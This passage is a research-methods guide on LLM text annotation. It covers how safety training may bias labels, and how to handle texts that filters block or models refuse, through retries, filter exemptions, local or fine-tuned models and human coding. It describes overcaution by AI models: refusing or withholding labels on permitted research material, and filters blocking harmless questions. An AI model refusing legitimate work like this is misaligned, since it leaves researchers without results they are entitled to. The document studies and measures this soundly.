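It is possible to distinguish a model that avoids a label from one that cannot recognise the content. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, does this with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let *H* be the share of offensive posts that a model labels offensive, and *F* the share of other posts that it wrongly labels offensive. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

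$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of post. The criterion, *c*, measures its bias, where a positive value means that it tends to withhold the label and a negative value means that it tends to apply it.

Kotte's error rates for two of the models, with the plain instructions, give these values:

| Task and model | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
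|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, Zephyr | 27.1% | 3.1% | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| Offensive language, Mistral | 68.8% | 16.5% | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech, Zephyr | 68.4% | 23.9% | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Hate speech, Mistral | 94.9% | 60.4% | 1.37 | −0.95 |

Zephyr missed nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets, but it distinguished them from other tweets almost as well as Mistral did. It differed from Mistral mainly in being much more biased against applying the offensive label. One would expect this pattern if training had made a model less likely to label text offensive.

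Mistral erred in the opposite direction on hate speech, labeling 60% of the non-hateful tweets as hateful. Safety training could plausibly cause this too, by making a model more likely to classify text as harmful. If safety training can bias labels in either direction, almost any result from a finished model will fit the theory. Kotte's three models also differ in their original training data and later training, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

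A correct total can also hide errors. Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, the true share, because its false alarms happened to offset the hateful tweets it missed.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

A better test would compare two versions of the same model. Laubrock compared six open-weight models before and after post-training, which covers everything that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training reduced their ability to tell the two apart (*d′*) by 0.34 on average. But it corrected the poor answers that several of the original models had given about whether statements containing a negation were true.

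Laubrock also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal states. The probes could often separate the two kinds of text even when the models' answers did not. If a probe could pick out pro-Russian posts that the model had labelled neutral, it would be less likely that the model chose that label because it could not recognise the stance.

Post-training teaches much more than safety, so comparing a model before and after it does not isolate the effect of safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, came closer by training two versions of one base model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 60,000 instruction examples. They then trained one version on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary ones. A model judge compared how useful the two versions' answers were for harmless questions that sounded sensitive. It preferred the version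 without safety examples for 57.9% of the English questions, but for only 41.6% on average in four other languages.

In a separate comparison of larger models, Yoon and colleagues found that safety training could make answers less useful while barely changing how often the models refused. These were free-form answers, so the result may not apply to labels. But it suggests that safety training may affect a model's other responses even when its refusal rate is low.

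To test Rogers and Zhang's claim, researchers could train a similar pair of models and have both label the Weibo posts, using several versions of the prompt. They would also need a harmless comparison, such as posts about sport with the labels "for", "against" and "neutral". If *N* is the share of posts labelled neutral, the effect of interest is

$$(N_{\text{safety}} - N_{\text{ordinary}})_{\text{war}} - (N_{\text{safety}} - N_{\text{ordinary}})_{\text{sport}}$$

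A positive value would mean that the safety examples increased neutral labels more for posts about the war than for posts about sport. A general habit of choosing "neutral" when in doubt would raise both differences by similar amounts, so its effect would largely cancel out. Experts who had not seen the models' answers would also have to label the posts, because some of the additional neutral labels might be correct.

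No published study seems to have run this test on stance or toxicity labels. Outside researchers could do it with open-weight base models, but for commercial models they would need the companies' help, because the companies do not release versions without safety training.

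## What can a researcher do about texts that come back without a label?

Missing labels are easier to deal with than biased ones because the researcher knows which texts they affect. Some remedies prevent failures, and others label the failed texts in another way. None resolves every failure, so a project on sensitive material usually also needs people to read a sample of the failed texts.

### A pilot on the most sensitive texts

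A small random pilot can easily miss the problem. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them abusive, a filter blocks 20% of the abusive posts and 0.5% of the others, or 2.45% overall. If a share *f* of the posts fail, a pilot of *n* posts has about a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of containing no failures. That chance is 29% for 50 random posts (0.9755⁵⁰), but about one in 70,000 for 50 abusive posts (0.8⁵⁰).

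The researcher doesn't yet know which posts are abusive, but can choose posts for a pilot by searching for slurs or asking someone who knows the material to pick the harshest examples. The failure rate in this pilot will be higher than in the full collection, so a random pilot is still useful for estimating how many posts overall will come back without a label.

Both pilots should use exactly the same set-up as the full job, since Eisner found that even one company's models can differ greatly. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of texts at the start of a study and again whenever the model changes. On a hosted service, it makes sense to rerun the pilot texts at regular intervals too, in case the filter changes.

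Some blocked requests succeed when the program sends them again. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how models combine evidence, OpenAI rejected four requests to gpt-6-luna as possible violations of its usage policy. All four received a valid answer on the first retry. Four requests are too few to show how often this works, but one retry adds little time or expense. The program should apply the same retry limit to every text and log each retry. Otherwise, some texts get more chances than others, and nobody can reconstruct the original failure rate.

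### Asking for a looser filter

If a provider lets customers adjust its filter, the researcher can choose the loosest available setting and record it. Turning off any part of the filter on Azure requires approval, and only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply.

Some customers report that Microsoft turned them down. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, describes a startup that handles sensitive material and had already set the filter to block only high-risk content. Microsoft rejected the startup's application with the reason "Unmanaged" and added that it was not accepting applications for managed status. Hussein (2025), in *Managed customers*, received the same reason despite apparently having a customer manager. Hussein was complaining about slow responses rather than blocked texts. Support staff told Müller, the developer of the transcription tool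 for psychiatrists, that they had forwarded the request for an exemption, but Müller saw no change.

These posts suggest that a researcher should find out whether the university has a Microsoft account team before building a project around an exemption, though they don't show how often Microsoft rejects applications. Even with an exemption, the model itself could still refuse.

### Running an open-weight model locally

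A local model avoids the provider's filter, but it may label less accurately than a commercial model.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found little difference between open-weight and commercial models on posts from Bluesky, a platform similar to X. The researchers asked four commercial and three open-weight models whether posts were rude, intolerant or threatening. The open-weight models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, although the researchers used Amazon's service for one of them. The open-weight models flagged 81% to 97% of the posts that broke the rules, compared with 72% to 98% for the commercial models. They correctly passed 91% to 100% of the acceptable posts, compared with 93% to 99% for the commercial models.

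Chou and colleagues handled missing labels differently for commercial and open-weight models, which makes the two harder to compare. When a provider's filter blocked a post, they counted the block as a "yes", so a commercial model got credit for a violation that its filter had caught. When an open-weight model exceeded the limit of 10,000 tokens, they dropped the post.

A local model may still refuse, as the Llama models did in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, so it also needs a pilot, preferably one that compares it with other open-weight models.

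### Training a classifier that cannot refuse

Researchers can also fine-tune a small language model, which means training it further on texts that people have labelled. The usual kind of fine-tuned classifier calculates a score for each category and does not write text, so it cannot refuse.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher 2026), a guide for political scientists, compares such classifiers with prompted models on the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts attacks into nine types. ConfliBERT is a small model that its developers first trained on texts about conflict. Confli-mBERT is a general-purpose model that Meher fine-tuned on 170,623 incidents from before 2017. The table gives F1 scores on a sample of 2,000 later incidents, with the prompted models in the last three columns.

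| Attack type | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 14B (local) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Assassination | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Armed assault | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Attack on a facility | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Hijacking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
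| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Barricade incident | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Average (macro-F1) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

ConfliBERT got every category right for 79.7% of incidents and Confli-mBERT for 75.8%, compared with 65.9% for Gemini, the best of the six prompted models. Meher concludes that fine-tuning is the better choice whenever labelled data exist.

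The results by attack type are more mixed. The fine-tuned models' largest advantage is on "Unknown", a residual label whose meaning they could learn from examples. Without that category, Gemini's average F1 would be 0.67, compared with 0.58 for Confli-mBERT and 0.72 for ConfliBERT. The scores for the rarest types are unreliable because the sample had only eight hijackings and 12 barricade incidents. It is also unclear whether the prompted models were given examples. According to the main text, the prompt contained none, but the appendix prints five.

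Meher doesn't report whether any model refused, so the study can't show how many labels lost to refusals a fine-tuned classifier would recover. It does show that a classifier can miss most of a category without refusing anything. In the full set of later incidents, Confli-mBERT found only 36 of 233 barricade incidents. For research on this rare category, that is as damaging as a filter that blocks it. Confli-mBERT can also return no attack type, because it gives each type a separate probability and assigns only those above 0.5.

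Computing costs hardly matter here. Fine-tuning Confli-mBERT cost $5 to $15, and it then labelled 37,709 incidents on a laptop in under six minutes. The same job would cost about $19 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The main expense is labelled data, and few projects have anything like 170,623 examples.

A much smaller set can be enough. For *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), Lee, Tian and colleagues collected 900 Reddit comments about three false claims, such as the claim that one couple owns almost all the water in California. People labelled each comment as belief in the claim, a fact-check, or other. RoBERTa, a small general-purpose model, was trained on about 240 comments per claim and reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 on unseen comments. The best of seven models without this training, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.50 when all seven were given the same generic labels.

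A classifier's training examples need to include texts that a large model would refuse or a filter would block. If a researcher saves money by training the classifier only on the large model's labels, the examples will include none of these texts, and the classifier may handle them badly.

### Giving the failures to a second model

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to label five of the 900 comments (0.6%) in the study by Lee and colleagues on grounds of its usage policy. They sent these five to an older version, Claude Sonnet 4, which labelled all of them.

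This substitution was almost certainly harmless. Even if the older model had mislabelled all five comments, any category's share could have changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues don't say which categories the five comments belonged to, but each category had 300 comments, so the five could have made up at most 1.7% of one category.

The five refusals matter much less than Sonnet's poor performance on the comments it did label. Its F1 for belief was only 0.17, the lowest of any model. Lee and colleagues think this is because safety training made Sonnet reluctant to say that a comment "spreads misinformation". But the label may just have described the category poorly. For the water claim, the human labellers counted outrage at billionaires as belief, and an angry comment doesn't obviously spread misinformation. When the researchers offered more specific labels for that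 claim, including "outrage" and "endorse", Sonnet's F1 for belief was 0.72. Better labels might have helped more than any treatment of the five refusals.

Mixing models becomes risky when failures are common or unevenly distributed. Let *m* be the share of texts that the first model failed to label. Let *e*₁ be the first model's net error on the texts it labelled, meaning the share it wrongly put in the category minus the share it wrongly left out. Let *e*₂ be the second model's net error on the failures. The error in the estimated prevalence is then

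$$(1-m)\,e_1 + m\,e_2$$

The second term is a new measurement error, and it affects only the texts that triggered a safeguard. It stays small if *m* is small in every group being compared, or if the second model's mistakes on these texts cancel out.

In the 10,000-post example, the first model's labels are all correct, and the filter blocks 200 abusive posts and 45 others. A second model that recognises 70% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others would label about 142 of the blocked posts abusive, giving an estimated prevalence of 9.4%. In the second group of posts, where the filter blocked only 50 abusive posts and 45 others, the estimate would be 9.9%. The true figure is 10% in both groups, so the second model reduces the false difference between them from 1.4 percentage points to about 0.5.

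If a second model labels the texts that the first one failed to label, a researcher has to compare its labels with human labels on those same texts. Testing it on texts that the first model labelled would not reveal how it errs on the failures, because the labelled texts are milder. A researcher can also use the second model for the whole collection, if it returns labels for everything. It may be less accurate overall, but its errors are less likely to differ between groups just because a filter blocked more posts in one of them.

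### Hand-coding a sample of the failures

People can label the failures directly, and a random sample is often enough. The prevalence in the whole collection is

$$p = (1-m)\,p_{\text{returned}} + m\,p_{\text{failed}}$$

where *p*_returned is the prevalence among texts with a label and *p*_failed is the prevalence among the failures, which the coders estimate. In the example, 8.2% of the returned posts and 81.6% of the blocked ones are abusive, so

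$$0.9755 \times 8.2\% + 0.0245 \times 81.6\% = 10.0\%$$

If people code *n* of the failures, their contribution to the standard error is about

$$m\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{failed}}\,(1-p_{\text{failed}})}{n}} = 0.0245 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.816 \times 0.184}{50}} = 0.0013$$

or 0.13 percentage points for 50 posts. Reading those 50 posts narrows the uncertainty about the blocked texts from a range of 8.0% to 10.45% (the worst-case bounds) to about 9.7% to 10.3%. The sample can be small because its error counts for only 2.45% of the total.

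The coders need a random sample of the failures, because the first 50 in the log might all come from one day or one forum. To compare groups, the researcher also needs a separate sample from each. In the example, 82% of the first group's blocked posts are abusive but only 53% of the second group's. Applying the combined figure of 74% to both would again create a false difference between the groups, with estimates of 9.8% and 10.2%.

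A researcher can also skip the coding and treat a block as a positive label, as Chou and colleagues did. In the example, this would give 10.45%, which is closer to the true value than the 8.2% from dropping the blocked posts. The remaining error equals the share of all posts that are harmless but blocked. The example assumes that this share is small, but it would be much larger with a filter that blocks ordinary questions about cancer or puzzles about shipping crates.

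The formula does not account for the drawbacks of human coding. Someone has to read the most disturbing texts in the collection, and people disagree about how to label them. Two people who labelled the Reddit comments for Lee and colleagues agreed on 83.4% of them. The formula also assumes that the returned labels are correct, or at least that their errors cancel out.

### Correcting wrong and missing labels together

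*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, a method that corrects for wrong labels. The researcher has a model label every text, then draws some texts at random for experts to label. Texts can have different chances of being drawn, but the researcher must know each text's chance, and none can be zero.

The method then trains a simple statistical model to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and other known facts, such as the author's party. For text *i*, let *ĝᵢ* be this prediction, *Yᵢ* the expert's label (1 for abusive, 0 for not), and *πᵢ* the chance of being drawn. Let *Rᵢ* be 1 if the expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise. The corrected value is

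$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

A text that no expert has read keeps its prediction. For a text that an expert has read, the method adds the error (the expert's label minus the prediction) to the prediction, after multiplying the error by 1/*πᵢ* so that it also represents similar texts outside the sample. Since *Rᵢ*/*πᵢ* averages 1 over all possible draws, the corrected value equals *Yᵢ* on average, even if the predictions are bad. To keep this true, the method predicts each text's label with a model that was not trained on that text. The researcher then uses the corrected values in place of labels to calculate a prevalence or run a regression.

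Egami and colleagues tested this on existing datasets, using labels from an older open-weight model, Flan-UL2, and 100 human labels per dataset. The table shows results for four datasets of about 500 texts. Coverage is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true prevalence, so it should be about 95%. The last two columns give the typical size of the error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points.

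| Task | Model's accuracy | Bias, model labels only | Coverage, model labels only | Coverage, corrected | Error, 100 human labels only | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 points | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 points | 67.2% | 94.0% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 points | 0% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 9.8 points | 17.4% | 94.1% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

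The correction reduced the bias to 0.1 points or less in all four. But where the model's labels were poor, as with toxicity and hate speech, the corrected estimates were hardly more precise than those from the 100 human labels alone.

The draw must include the texts that failed. If a researcher draws only from texts with a valid label, *πᵢ* is zero for every failure, and no expert label can represent those texts. The method would then estimate the prevalence among the returned texts only, and in the example it would give a confidence interval around 8.2% that looks sound. The same thing happens if coders skip drawn texts because they are too upsetting.

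The method also requires a label from the language model for every text. A researcher can record each failure as a third value, "no label", alongside "abusive" and "not abusive". This should work because the method doesn't need the language model's labels to be accurate, and the statistical model can learn that posts with "no label" are usually abusive.

A simple random draw of 500 posts from the 10,000 would include only about 12 of the 245 failures. It is better to draw 50 from the failures (*π* = 0.204) and 450 from the rest (*π* = 0.046). Suppose that the prediction for every failure is 0.8 and the experts find 41 of the 50 abusive. The corrected values for the failures then add up to

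$$245 \times 0.8 + 4.9 \times (41 \times 0.2 - 9 \times 0.8) = 201$$

where 4.9 is 1/*π*. This is the same as applying the experts' 82% to all 245 failures, so it matches the simple correction. If the 450 other posts reveal wrong labels, the method corrects for those as well. The corrected values are useful only in aggregate. An abusive post that an expert has read gets 1.78 here, which means nothing as a label for that post.

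A valid correction may still miss real effects. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses on 37 labelling tasks. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method brought false positives down to the expected level, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels gave false positives about 10% of the time. This doesn't contradict Egami and colleagues, since a valid confidence interval is often wide. A researcher who needs to detect a small difference will need more human labels.

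The experts' labels may be wrong too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to projects where ordinary coders label the sampled texts and an expert reviews only some of them. The expert can focus on texts where the coders disagree, but must also review some where they agree, and each text's probability of being reviewed must again be known. In the paper's tests, the extended method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the reviewed texts.

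Other recent methods get more out of human labels, but they need model output that failed texts lack. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) gets more precise regressions by keeping the model's probability for each category instead of just its final label, but a blocked text has no such probabilities. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets researchers check the estimate as human labels arrive and stop once it is precise enough. It assumes the model has labeled every text, so the researcher would again have to give the failures a value of their own.

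### What to report

Existing checklists cover much of what a reader needs to know. TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical research reproduced in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026), includes the model's version and settings, and the date of use if the model is closed. In GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), researchers fill in separate entries when several models do different jobs, which would include a second model that labels the failures. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which is about screening articles for literature reviews, recommends reporting the rate of invalid outputs, their suspected cause and the rule for handling them.

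*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) shows that a paper can report missing outputs briefly. GPT-5 refused 195 of 82,935 requests (0.24%). Another 84 requests returned nothing: 74 failed in transmission, nine reached the length limit and one came back empty. The researchers report that they did not retry these 84, although their published plan said they would. Because they had saved every raw reply, they could repair an earlier parsing fault that had left only 15.6% of 67,340 requests with ratings.

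*GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, excluded refusals and then repeated the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question. For sensitive texts, this replacement is a weak check, and worst-case bounds are a stronger one, because the texts that come back without a label are probably not typical.

A report on a labelling project should therefore give:

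- Model version: the exact identifier, and which model labelled which texts if there was more than one.
- Date: the first and last day of labelling, and of any reruns.
- Host: the company or computer that ran the model, and whether the texts went through an API or an app.
- Settings: the full prompt, temperature, length limit, output format, filter thresholds and number of retries.
- Failures by cause: separate counts of blocked requests, refusals, cut-off or malformed answers and lost connections, each with the number of texts sent.
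- Failures by class or group: the return rate for each group, and the classes that people found in a random sample of the failures. In the example, the filter blocked 2.45% of one group's posts and 0.95% of the other's, and 41 of the 50 coded posts from the first group were abusive.
- Scoring rule: whether failures were dropped, counted as errors, given a default label or coded by people, and what happened to refusals that also contained a label.
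- Results under the bounds: the main finding with every failure counted as negative and then as positive, beside the estimate from hand-coding.
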